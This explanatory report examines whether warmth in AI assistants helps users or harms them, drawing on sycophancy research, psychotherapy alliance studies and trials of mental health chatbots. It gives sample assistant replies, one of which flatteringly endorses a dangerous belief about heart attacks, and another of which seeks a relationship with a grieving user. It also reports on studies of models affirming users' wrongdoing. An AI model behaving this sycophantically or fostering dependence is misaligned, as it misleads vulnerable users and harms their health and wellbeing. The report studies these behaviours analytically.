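# Is warmth in an AI assistant a capability, a risk factor, or both?

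## What warmth means, and what would make it a capability or a risk factor

Warmth in an AI assistant is the degree to which its replies lead people to infer good intent, friendliness and care. Developers try to make their models warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", that Anthropic wants its models to keep up a "warm relationship" with users, and that the makers of Replika design it for friendship and romance. Replika is a companion app, a product whose main purpose is an ongoing friendly or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship,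 social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

Researchers disagree about what a warm style does to these people. It might help them talk about things they would otherwise keep to themselves, or make good advice easier to take. It might also lead them to believe wrong answers, or to want the assistant's company more than is good for them. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part comes from using the word "warmth" for several different things.

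### One message, four replies

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant late one evening. Her father died of a heart attack in the spring, she has felt low ever since, and she lives alone. At least, she adds, she knows that coughing hard will stop a heart attack if she ever has one. The belief is false, and it is dangerous if she spends time coughing when she should be calling an ambulance. (The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary of Ibrahim's study under the same title, gives this myth as one that most models reject and that a warmer model might indulge.) Here are four ways an assistant could answer her:

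- Neutral and correct: "Coughing does not stop a heart attack. If you think you are having one, call an ambulance at once."
- Warm and correct: "That sounds like a very hard year, and it makes sense that your own heart is on your mind. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, though. If you ever think you are having one, please call an ambulance at once."
- Warm and sycophantic: "That sounds like a very hard year. You're right about the coughing, and it's wonderful that you've found a way to protect yourself!"
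- Relationship-seeking: "My heart sank when I read that. I've lost someone too, and I know those evenings. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, so promise me you'd call an ambulance. And come and find me tomorrow, I'll be wondering how you are."

The neutral reply and the warm, correct one give the same medical advice, but the warm one adds expressed empathy, which means words that recognise and respond to a person's feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. Warmth is the reader's impression of the text. Expressed empathy often creates that impression, but a reply can have either one without the other. Most people will find "Happy to help, good luck with the interview!" warm, although it doesn't respond to a feeling. "We acknowledge your sadness" names a feeling but doesn't come across as warm.

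Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that make a reply less accurate or its advice worse. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference or a view of herself), the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the reply less honest or less sound. The damage can be a falsehood, a missing correction or an unexamined premise. The reply that praises the coughing plan meets all three conditions. The warm, correct reply shifts towards the woman's grief but stays accurate about heart attacks, so it doesn't meet the third. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items so far, but it is useful because it doesn't treat warmth, politeness or appropriate empathy as sycophantic in themselves.

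Sycophancy also doesn't need a warm voice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions and self-image. In their example, a person writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them, which flatters the person while contradicting what they said. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an account of the same research, reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model answered that this seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A developer who checked only for the kind of gushing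 people associate with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed would miss that reply.

The relationship-seeking reply is accurate about heart attacks, so it isn't sycophantic about them, but the assistant acts as a would-be friend. Kirk and colleagues divide this behaviour into human-like cues (personality, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience) and actions that build a relationship, such as gradually confiding in the user and showing that it is invested in her. The example does all of this through the sinking heart, the invented bereavement and the request to come back tomorrow. Human-like cues and warmth can also occur separately. A sarcastic chatbot that has a name and makes puns is human-like but cold, while the warm, correct reply never uses the word "I".

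Real systems and experiments both mix these ingredients. Ibrahim and colleagues made their models warmer by training them to express empathy and to use inclusive pronouns, an informal register and validating language. Validation is especially close to sycophancy. An assistant can validate the woman's feeling by telling her that her fear makes sense, but if it says the same about her plan, it validates a mistake.

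### Why people look for warmth at all

The concept of warmth comes from social psychology. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth covers perceived intent, including friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Competence covers perceived ability, including intelligence, skill and efficacy. They argue that these two judgments have an evolutionary origin, because an animal that meets a stranger needs to know first whether the stranger means it harm, and then whether the stranger can cause any.

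In the research they review, the two dimensions account for 82% of the variance in how people perceive everyday social behaviour. People also seem to judge warmth before competence. When they see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgements of trustworthiness are the closest to those they would make with more time, followed by their judgements of competence. Warmth also affects how people interpret ability. In a 1946 study by Solomon Asch, students thought a warm, intelligent person was wise and a cold, intelligent person was sly.

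Fiske and colleagues also find that when people judge an individual, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to rise together, though only modestly. A friendly assistant might therefore seem better informed than it is. They also find that people treat kind behaviour as weak evidence of good character, since anyone can be nice when it suits them, but give a single hostile act a lot of weight. This is a sensible defence against charming strangers, but it is less clear how well it works on an assistant that is never hostile because its developer chose its tone.

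People judge AI on the same dimensions. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 participants, on systems ranging from virtual assistants to chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners. Participants described the systems in terms of warmth and competence, and generally found them more competent than warm. The best predictor of perceived warmth was whether a system's interests seemed to align with the person's own.

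In the last of the nine studies, 1,040 people played a game for money with AI partners. Each player began a round with 10 tokens and chose how many to give to the other, who received five times that amount. McKee and colleagues had trained some partners to share more than others, and participants rated the sharers as warmer (3.08 on average, against 2.26 for the most selfish partners). People who saw more warmth in their partner at the start also gave more in the first round, while first impressions of competence made no detectable difference. Impressions of warmth in this game largely reflected how inclined a partner was to share, whereas a chatbot's warm phrasing doesn't guarantee that it will act in the user's interest.

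McKee's participants mostly judged systems that could not hold a conversation. With language models, the gap in warmth may have closed. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated such models about as warm as other humans, and more competent. But warmth still appears to affect trust. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz, 2026), 400 US residents played a trust game and trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partners were low in warmth.

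### What warmth might change in a user

Trust is an attitude. The effects that people hope for or worry about lie further along, in what users do, say and feel.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Acting on or accepting what an assistant says | The woman resolves to call an ambulance because the assistant advised it |
| Overreliance | Accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong | She coughs through chest pain because the assistant endorsed her plan |
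| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the assistant, or distress at being separated from it | She cannot settle at night without talking to it |
| Self-disclosure | Telling the assistant personal or sensitive things about oneself | She mentions her father's death and her low mood |
| Vulnerability | A person's susceptibility to harm from an interaction, whether present beforehand or increased by it | Grief and isolation make bad advice riskier for her; months of nightly chats might isolate her further |
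| Help-seeking | Turning to other people or professional services for support | She rings her sister or books a doctor's appointment |

Studies measure these things in ways that only roughly fit the definitions. Kirk and colleagues, for example, use "separation distress" as their main sign of attachment, measured by asking how sad participants felt each week when the conversations ended. Their reliance score covers acting on the assistant's advice and using its information, but also wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, which is arguably closer to dependence. Their self-disclosure score records how comfortable people felt sharing personal information, rather than what they actually typed.

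Most terms in the table describe things that can be good or bad, depending on the circumstances. Telling an assistant about chest pain can lead to better advice, but it also leaves a sensitive record with a company. Reliance is good when the answer is good. Overreliance is the exception because it is an error by definition.

### Capability, risk factor, or both

In this report, a capability is a trait that causes better outcomes for the user, and a risk factor is a trait that raises the probability of harm. AI researchers usually use "capability" more loosely, for anything a system can do, such as translating or writing code. Warmth obviously meets that definition, which would leave little to investigate.

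Both definitions make a causal claim, but common usage of "risk factor" tends to blur it. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found the term in 59 of them, some of which implied causation without stating it. According to Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, a risk factor need only come before the disorder and correlate with it. Because something can meet this standard without causing the disorder, Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) had proposed criteria for distinguishing causal risk factors from markers. A risk factor is causal if changing it changes the outcome, while a marker only helps identify who is in danger.

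Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, give the example of yellow fingers, which go along with lung cancer because smoking causes both. They also describe an expensive mistake about high-density lipoprotein cholesterol, which predicts heart disease. Researchers assumed for decades that it was worth treating, and a new class of drugs failed before it became clear that this cholesterol doesn't cause the disease.

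Warmth could be correlated with harm without causing it, in two ways. Lonely people may choose warm chatbots, so heavy users of warm chatbots would be lonelier than average even if the chatbots had no effect on them. Or the training that makes a model warm may also make it sycophantic, and the sycophancy may cause all the harm. A developer who responded by making the tone cooler would fix neither the loneliness nor the sycophancy.

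Warmth can also be a capability and a causal risk factor at once, because the two labels can refer to different outcomes. As a made-up example, suppose an assistant answers 1,000 health questions and gets 900 right. Users accept 60% of its answers when it is neutral and 70% when it is warm, whether the answers are right or wrong. Warmth then leads them to accept 90 more correct answers and 10 more false ones. This is a net benefit if a false answer does less than nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which may well not be the case for questions about chest pain. Warmth could also do net harm if it makes the answers less accurate, or if it increases users' acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones.

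Whether warmth helps or harms also depends on the user. A person too ashamed to describe a symptom may get help only because the assistant seemed kind, while that same kindness may lead someone who has the same symptom and usually asks the assistant instead of a doctor to put off an appointment.

Whether something counts as a risk factor can also depend on the period studied. Kraemer describes a hypothetical disorder that strikes 30% of the people who have some trait, nearly always early in life, and 50% of the people who lack it, mostly later. The trait counts as a risk factor before the age of about 18 but as protective over a whole lifetime. Warmth might follow the opposite course, comforting people at first but leaving them worse off after a year of nightly conversations. A study that ended after one conversation would record only the comfort.

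Even a causal risk factor may be too weak to matter. Kirk and colleagues express its size as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must encounter the factor for one more of them to come to harm. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. If 24% of people using a warm assistant became dependent on it, compared with 20% of people using a neutral one, the difference would be 0.04 and the number needed to harm would be 25. Kraemer, who uses the same quantity under another name, warns that no single threshold separates important effects from trivial ones. Risky surgery on 500 patients to prevent one case of heart disease would be hard to justify, while giving the same 500 half a baby aspirin a day might be fine. So a number needed to harm of 25 would be alarming if the harm were a suicide attempt, but much less so if it were a mild wish to keep chatting.

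### What different kinds of study can show

Correlations alone cannot show whether warmth causes any of this. Schooling and Jones give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which appeared in observational studies to protect women against both heart disease and accidents. Hormones have no obvious way of preventing accidents, so the women who took them probably differed from the others in some way the studies had not captured. People who choose a warm chatbot could also differ from those who don't. A randomised experiment deals with this by assigning people to versions by chance, so that loneliness, gullibility and even traits nobody thought to measure are spread roughly equally across the groups. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the version caused the difference. Kirk's study randomly assigned participants to models that were more or less relationship-seeking,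 so differences between those groups are causal evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the month-long study and a second study with a single conversation, so they label comparisons between the two as non-causal.

Randomisation shows that a version had an effect, but not which part of the version caused it. Suppose half of a group of grieving users got the neutral reply above and the other half got the relationship-seeking one, and the second half came back more often the next day. The cause might be the empathy, the invented bereavement or the request to return. Kirk's trial has this limit because its method turns simulated emotion, humour, claims of lived experience and the other traits up or down together.

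The remedy is to vary the traits separately. Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine being in a personal conflict and read one AI reply. The reply either took their side or didn't, and its style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Taking the reader's side raised people's sense of being in the right by roughly 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 28%. Style had no significant effect on either, alone or in combination with taking the reader's side. This is good evidence that agreement caused the effects, at least for judgements made after reading one reply about an imagined quarrel. The study provides little evidence about attachment, which might depend heavily on style.

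Traits can also change each other's effects, and only an experiment that tests every combination of them can show this. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) tested 224 people with chatbots that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted their stance to the user or kept it. Adapting lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral. An experiment with only complimentary chatbots would have suggested that adapting to users' views lowers trust in general.

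Some traits are still hard to separate because users associate them with each other. In Kirk's trial, participants whose model had no access to their earlier chats rated it 13 points more personalised, on a 100-point scale, when it was relationship-seeking. The association seems to run the other way too, since *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which users who thought a chatbot was personalised also thought it was warm. In Cheng's experiment, the warm replies were also the human-like ones, so even that careful design cannot isolate the effect of warmth.

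## Research on human helpers: the therapeutic alliance and the warm clinician

Psychotherapy researchers have studied the relationship between helper and client for decades, so their work is a natural place to look for evidence that warmth helps people. They usually measure the therapeutic alliance, or working relationship, which is broader than warmth. The psychologist Edward Bordin proposed in the 1970s that the alliance has three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks that will achieve them, and an emotional bond. Bordin meant the idea to fit every school of therapy, though he expected different therapies to make different demands on the relationship.

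Suppose the grieving woman from the earlier example starts seeing a therapist. They agree on a goal if both want her to sleep through the night and see her friends again, but not if the therapist mainly wants to discuss her childhood. They agree on a task if she can see the point of keeping a diary of her low moods. The bond is her trust in the therapist and her sense that the therapist cares what happens to her.

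### Measuring an alliance

Researchers measure the alliance with questionnaires, most often the Working Alliance Inventory or one derived from it. The full inventory has 36 items covering the three parts of the alliance, and a client's answers add up to a single score. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) gives some typical statements from alliance questionnaires: "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare", "My therapist and I respect each other" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

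The bond is the part of the alliance closest to warmth, because believing that someone is concerned for your welfare is more or less what it means to find them warm. But agreeing with a rather brusque therapist on what to work on would also raise a client's total score. Alliance questionnaires also differ from one another. Flückiger and colleagues counted 39 of them in the research they reviewed, and even the best-established ones share less than half their variance.

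A conversation they reproduce, from the fifth session of a treatment for anxiety, shows how one part of the alliance can be strong while another is weak. The client says that he trusts the therapist as the expert and wants to hear what to do, so the bond seems fine, but he also thinks the diary he has agreed to keep is silly. The therapist asks what is silly about it, rather than offering more reassurance or dropping the diary. The client's answers reveal things that a friendlier tone would not have uncovered. He misses a wilder side of himself from before his marriage, is a little afraid of looking at it honestly, and isn't sure whether to discuss the diary with his wife.

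### How strongly the alliance predicts recovery

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of r = .278 between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face therapy. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with the alliance, which is about 8%. The other 92% is associated with other factors, including how ill patients were to begin with, what happened in their lives during treatment, and measurement error.

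The result behind the eight per cent figure looks larger when expressed as a difference between groups. The usual conversion, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), gives a d of about .58. For two equally large groups of patients, one with strong alliances and one with weak ones, this means the average outcome would be about .58 standard deviations better in the strong group. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random patient from the strong group would do better than a random patient from the weak group about two times in three.

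The link is also fairly general. Only 2% of the 295 results were negative, and the correlation did not differ significantly between cognitive behavioural, psychodynamic, humanistic and other therapies. It was weaker for people with substance use disorders (.14) and eating disorders (.15) than for people with depression (.26).

The result most relevant to chatbots may be the one for remote therapy. In 23 samples of people who had therapy over the internet or by email, video or phone, the correlation between alliance and outcome was .275, almost exactly the same as for therapy in person. Some researchers had expected the alliance to matter less at a distance. Evidently clients can form a useful alliance without sharing a room with the therapist, but whether they can form one with a chatbot is a question for trials of chatbots.

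People with weaker alliances are also more likely to drop out of therapy. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010), a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 1,301 participants, found an effect size of d = .55, with a stronger link in longer treatments. Flückiger and colleagues later found a smaller correlation with dropout, .18 (a d of about .37). Their dropout data came almost entirely from people in treatment for substance use, who may leave for many reasons besides a poor relationship with the therapist.

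### Feeling understood, and hearing empathic words

Research on empathy may be more relevant to warmth than research on the alliance, which mixes several things. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found that a therapist's empathy predicted outcomes about as well as the alliance did (r = .28). Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, which check whether a therapist is right about what the client is thinking or feeling. One possible explanation is that feeling understood helps clients even when the therapist is somewhat mistaken. Another is that clients who are doing well rate their therapists generously.

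Five years later, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) examined what therapists actually say. An empathic reflection is a reply meant to show the client that the therapist has understood, for instance by putting the client's feeling into words. Trainers teach it as a basic skill, and it is the nearest thing in therapy to what this report calls expressed empathy. Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients, the researchers found virtually no relation between the use of reflections and how well therapy went (r = .02). This held whether they measured the client's next remark, the session as a whole or the client's state after treatment. Reflections in which the therapist guesses at something the client has not quite said did no better than simple ones.

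So clients tend to do well when they feel understood, but not when they simply hear more empathic sentences. Elliott and colleagues think timing and accuracy explain the gap, since their analysis counted reflections without assessing their quality. They describe a client, Paula, whose therapist makes an over-ambitious guess about why she feels like a failure. Paula sighs, says nothing for almost nine seconds and then says no. Counting reflections would give that guess the same weight as one that made her feel understood. Therapists may also reflect more when a client is struggling, which would hide a real benefit in the averages. And the correlation between perceived empathy and outcome may be partly due to clients feeling grateful for their recovery.

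Whichever explanation is right, the result should worry anyone who plans to make an assistant more helpful by adding sympathetic phrases. A language model can reflect the user's feelings in every reply, but the research on therapists gives little reason to think that doing so more often helps.

### Does a good alliance make people better?

All the figures so far are correlations, and they could mislead. Suppose a client starts sleeping better in the second week of therapy because a noisy neighbour has moved out. She feels more hopeful, likes her therapist more and decides that the diary was a good idea. Her alliance score goes up and predicts her recovery, but the alliance did not contribute to it. Or she may be someone who gets on well with most people and would have recovered quickly with any therapist.

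If improvement affects alliance ratings, ratings made late in treatment should correlate more strongly with outcomes than early ones, and they do. The correlation is .30 for alliances rated near the end and .22 for those rated in the first five sessions. This isn't decisive, because measurements taken close together nearly always correlate better. But it does make the early figure safer to use, and that figure corresponds to about 5% of the variation in outcomes instead of 8%.

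A more direct check is to adjust for how ill people were at the start and how much they had already improved. In 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without such adjustments, Flückiger and colleagues found that adjustment lowered it from .25 to .22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A follow-up, *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020), compared adjusted and unadjusted figures in 60 samples and found a similar pattern. However, adjustment only accounts for factors that researchers measured, and they probably didn't measure factors like the neighbour.

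Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing each patient with herself. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, collected records from each of the first seven sessions for 5,350 patients across 17 datasets. They tested whether a patient's symptoms were milder than usual in the week after she rated the alliance higher than usual. Because the comparison is within one person, a friendly temperament or a mild illness can't explain the result.

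They found that the alliance and symptoms affect each other. When the alliance was one standard deviation better than usual for that patient, her symptoms at the next session were about .065 standard deviations lower. When her symptoms were one standard deviation worse than usual at the start of a session, she rated the alliance about .148 standard deviations lower at the end of it. The researchers warn against concluding that symptoms affect the alliance twice as much as the alliance affects symptoms, since the first effect was measured over about a week and the second over about 50 minutes. They describe a spiral in which feeling better improves the relationship, which in turn helps the patient feel better.

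The spiral is weak, though, at least from one session to the next. Improvements in the alliance had less effect on patients with more severe symptoms and more effect on those who already had a good relationship with their therapist. Even this design can't rule out other explanations, such as good news midweek that raises both ratings. A generally cheerful mood could also raise both, since the same patient supplied them.

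### Is it the therapist or the client?

Comparing therapists provides some of the best evidence that the alliance is not only a by-product of recovery. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, studied 331 clients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Clients filled in the Working Alliance Inventory before their fourth session and, at the beginning and end of therapy, a 45-item questionnaire about distress, relationships and daily functioning.

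The researchers then separated differences between therapists in their clients' average alliance scores from differences between clients of the same therapist. Clients of a therapist whose average was one standard deviation above the mean finished 5.8 points better off on the distress questionnaire, in a sample whose mean score fell by about 14 points during treatment. Among clients of the same therapist, those with higher alliance scores did not do significantly better. If a high score merely reflected early improvement, those clients should have done better too, since every caseload includes clients who improve early.

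This fits the view that some therapists are good at building alliances and that their clients benefit, but it's hardly proof. The average therapist in the study had only about four clients, and the estimate for clients of the same therapist was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The centres did not assign clients at random. A therapist who builds good alliances may also be better at other things, such as working out what is wrong.

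Later research has only partly confirmed the pattern. In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) analysed 152 studies and again found that therapists' contribution mattered, even after controlling for who did the ratings and for study design. But Alice Coyne, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, notes that the few studies to separate the two kinds of difference have had mixed results, and suggests that the answer may vary from one therapist to another.

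A therapist's manner could also explain only a limited share of the differences in clients' outcomes. In *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists* (Wampold and Brown, 2005), an analysis of 6,146 patients and about 581 therapists, the therapist accounted for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. That 5% includes the effects of skill, experience and judgement as well as warmth. Still, Nook and Zaki (2026), reviewing research on empathy, report that clients' results depend more on which therapist they see than on which type of therapy they receive. The 5% figure might also understate what warmth can do, since thoroughly cold people probably seldom become therapists, or don't last. The difference in warmth between a curt assistant and a kind one could be larger than the difference between two trained professionals.

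### Randomised trials of warm clinicians

An experiment would settle much of this, but Flückiger and colleagues argue that assigning patients to a bad alliance would be unethical and wouldn't even make sense, because two people build an alliance together. A clinician's manner is easier to vary, particularly in a short medical appointment. Medical researchers have varied it in studies of the placebo effect, the part of a patient's improvement that comes from the setting and the encounter rather than the treatment itself.

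The best-known of these trials is *Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2008), which involved 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a long-term condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. The researchers wanted to separate three things that normally come together when someone sees a doctor: being observed, going through the ritual of a treatment, and having a supportive practitioner. They randomly assigned patients to a waiting list, sham acupuncture from a practitioner who kept the interaction to a minimum, or the same sham acupuncture from a supportive practitioner. After three weeks, they randomised the patients in the two acupuncture groups again for the second half of the trial (Quilty and Conboy, 2012, *Relationship of treatment beliefs to subject blinding*).

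Researchers can measure the effect of the ritual by comparing the waiting list with the minimal group, and the effect of the relationship by comparing the two acupuncture groups. Sham needles never pierce the skin, so real acupuncture can't explain any improvement in either group. In *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"*, Howe, Leibowitz and Crum (2019) draw on sham acupuncture and related research to argue that how a clinician treats people changes the size of a placebo effect.

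Howe and colleagues also try to identify which aspects of the clinician's behaviour are responsible, using the two dimensions from social psychology described earlier, competence and warmth. Patients who find a doctor competent think the doctor "gets it", meaning the illness and its treatment, while patients who find a doctor warm think the doctor "gets me". Howe and colleagues propose that the two work together and that clinicians don't need to trade one for the other. Some behaviour, such as explaining a diagnosis in plain words that fit the patient's situation, conveys both.

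Lauren Howe, Parker Goyer and Alia Crum had already tested the idea in 2017, in an experiment with 164 people. According to *Placebo and the law of identification*, a review of placebo research, a physician pricked each participant's skin with histamine, which makes it itch and swell, and then applied a cream. Some participants heard that the cream would stop the reaction, and others that it would make it worse. The physician acted with high or low warmth, competence or both. Participants who expected relief had a smaller skin reaction than people who got no cream, and those who expected a worse one had a larger reaction.

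The acupuncture trial tested several supportive behaviors together, much as Kirk's chatbot study combined several friendly traits. Varying warmth and competence separately, by contrast, can show whether a kind manner works without apparent expertise. The histamine experiment also shows that a clinician's words can worsen a bodily reaction as well as ease it. If warmth strengthens the effect of a clinician's suggestions, it will also strengthen the effect of harmful ones, which is one reason to care whether a warm assistant's answers are right.

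The trials make it more plausible that a clinician's manner can cause patients to feel better. They do not show that warmth has an effect as large as the .58 standard deviations from the alliance research. That figure also includes agreement on goals and tasks, and it may partly reflect patients who rated the alliance highly because they were already recovering. A milder stomach ache after sham treatment is also not the same kind of benefit as recovery from depression over several months.

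### What an assistant would be missing

Even if warmth explained a good share of therapists' success, it would do so among people with training and clinical experience that an assistant lacks. In the larger counselling-centre study from which Baldwin and colleagues drew their data, the therapists averaged nearly seven years of experience, and more than three-quarters had a master's or doctoral degree. Their training is supposed to teach them when sympathy helps and when it lets a client avoid something. An assistant can learn a therapist's phrasing from text without learning the judgement behind it.

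Therapists also limit their time with clients. A typical session lasts about 50 minutes, usually once a week, and the clients in Baldwin's study attended about seven sessions. Between sessions, the grieving woman would have to try things out on her own or with her sister. Therapists plan from the beginning for therapy to end, so a client who no longer needs the therapist counts as a success. A general-purpose assistant is available at any hour, and its use has no planned end.

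The research on dropout means something different for AI assistants. A client who keeps coming back because of a strong alliance gets more of a treatment that has a good record of helping people, but a user who keeps coming back to a warm assistant may be getting either help or company that takes the place of help. Developers who read the dropout findings as a case for keeping users engaged would be assuming that more contact is better, which is what they need to show.

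Therapists must also be willing to disagree. Flückiger and colleagues advise them to create a warm bond, but add that agreeing on goals and tasks doesn't mean simply accepting what the patient wants, and that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation. Relationships in therapy go through ruptures, which are breakdowns or dips in the alliance, and the therapist who asked about the silly diary risked a small one. Treatment tends to go less well if nobody repairs them.

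A sycophantic assistant would avoid ruptures by giving in to the user. It might even score very well on the Working Alliance Inventory, since a user whose assistant accepts everything she proposes can truthfully report that they agree on what she should work on. Such agreement with a human therapist usually reflects some joint effort to find out what the problem is, whereas with an assistant it could mean only that the assistant has never objected.

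## Trials of health chatbots: does warmth improve outcomes or help-seeking?

People rate their alliance with health chatbots about as highly as clients rate theirs with therapists. Two of the most studied chatbots, the apps Woebot and Wysa, teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Wysa users felt a bond comparable to the one clients form in face-to-face CBT. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on Woebot has found much the same.

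Neither app needed fluent conversation to achieve this. When Xu, Lee and colleagues studied them for *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (2025), both ran mainly on scripts, and Woebot's users had to pick most of their replies from a menu. Twenty-six students used each app for two weeks and kept a diary, and 18 of them reported at least a light bond with one of the two. Some students wanted to lead the conversation, which Wysa allows because it mostly listens, while others wanted the chatbot to lead, as Woebot does by choosing a topic and coaching the user through it. The students cared about kind replies, privacy and whether the advice worked, so a bond may partly result from getting useful help.

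High alliance scores also seem fairly easy to get. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a randomised comparison of AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy and CBT for social anxiety, participants reported a strong alliance in the first week, and their scores rose only slightly over the next three. The type of therapy made no difference. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues mention a study in which people were willing to rate their alliance even with a self-help book, though a chatbot scored clearly higher (d = .83).

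### The Therabot trial

The most impressive symptom results come from Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College trained on expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four weeks and no prompts for the next four, and 104 to a waiting list.

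Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Therabot users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list in all three conditions, after both four and eight weeks. The percentages measure change within the Therabot group alone, so part of each drop may not be due to the chatbot, since people on a waiting list often improve somewhat too.

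Users gave Therabot an average alliance score of 3.59 out of 5, which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. The psychotherapy scores come from other studies, since nobody in the trial saw a human therapist. Therabot's scores also varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.27), so some users felt very close to it and others felt little connection.

Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot and often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend", and suggested that they felt comfortable because a bot wouldn't judge them. Outside trials, a link between alliance and use also appears in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people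 who use chatbots for this purpose. Those who reported a stronger alliance used them somewhat more often (a correlation of .26), though the survey can't show which led to which.

Staff also supervised Therabot. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. A similar chatbot might have worse results without supervision.

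### Why a waiting list can't isolate warmth

The trial is good evidence that access to Therabot helped people, but it could not isolate the effect of the chatbot's warmth, because the people on the waiting list also went without the CBT exercises, the daily prompts, the chance to put their worries into words at any hour, and the hope that comes with starting a new treatment.

Suppose depression scores fall by 3 points among people on a waiting list and by 7 points among people using a warm chatbot. The chatbot is responsible for 4 points of improvement. If a curt chatbot with the same exercises would also have lowered scores by 7 points, warmth contributed nothing. If the curt one would have lowered them by only 4 points, warmth contributed 3 of the 4. The trial's results would be the same in both cases because it didn't include a curt chatbot.

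Other studies vary in how well their designs can isolate the effect of warmth. Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 users of a mental health chatbot for up to ten weeks without a comparison group, so their symptoms might have changed over that time anyway. An early trial of Woebot in 70 American students found a moderate benefit for depression (d = .44) compared with written information. Because both groups were given something, the benefit is harder to attribute to that alone. Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, list this trial among 14 studies, along with one of a Chinese chatbot called XiaoE. In that trial, 148 students used XiaoE, a generic chatbot or an e-book, and XiaoE did best on both depression and alliance. Conversation alone can't explain the result, since students with the generic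 chatbot could also converse, but XiaoE presumably differed from that chatbot in its therapy content as well as its manner.

Im and Woo list no comparison between a warm and a cool version of the same chatbot. Only two of the 14 studies, those of XiaoE and Therabot, reported on the alliance. Some programmes with little room for a relationship also did well. One sent CBT to 103 young adults by text message and reduced depression by about .76 standard deviations, not far below the .85 that Im and Woo give for Therabot. The trials involved different people, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that much of the benefit may come from the exercises.

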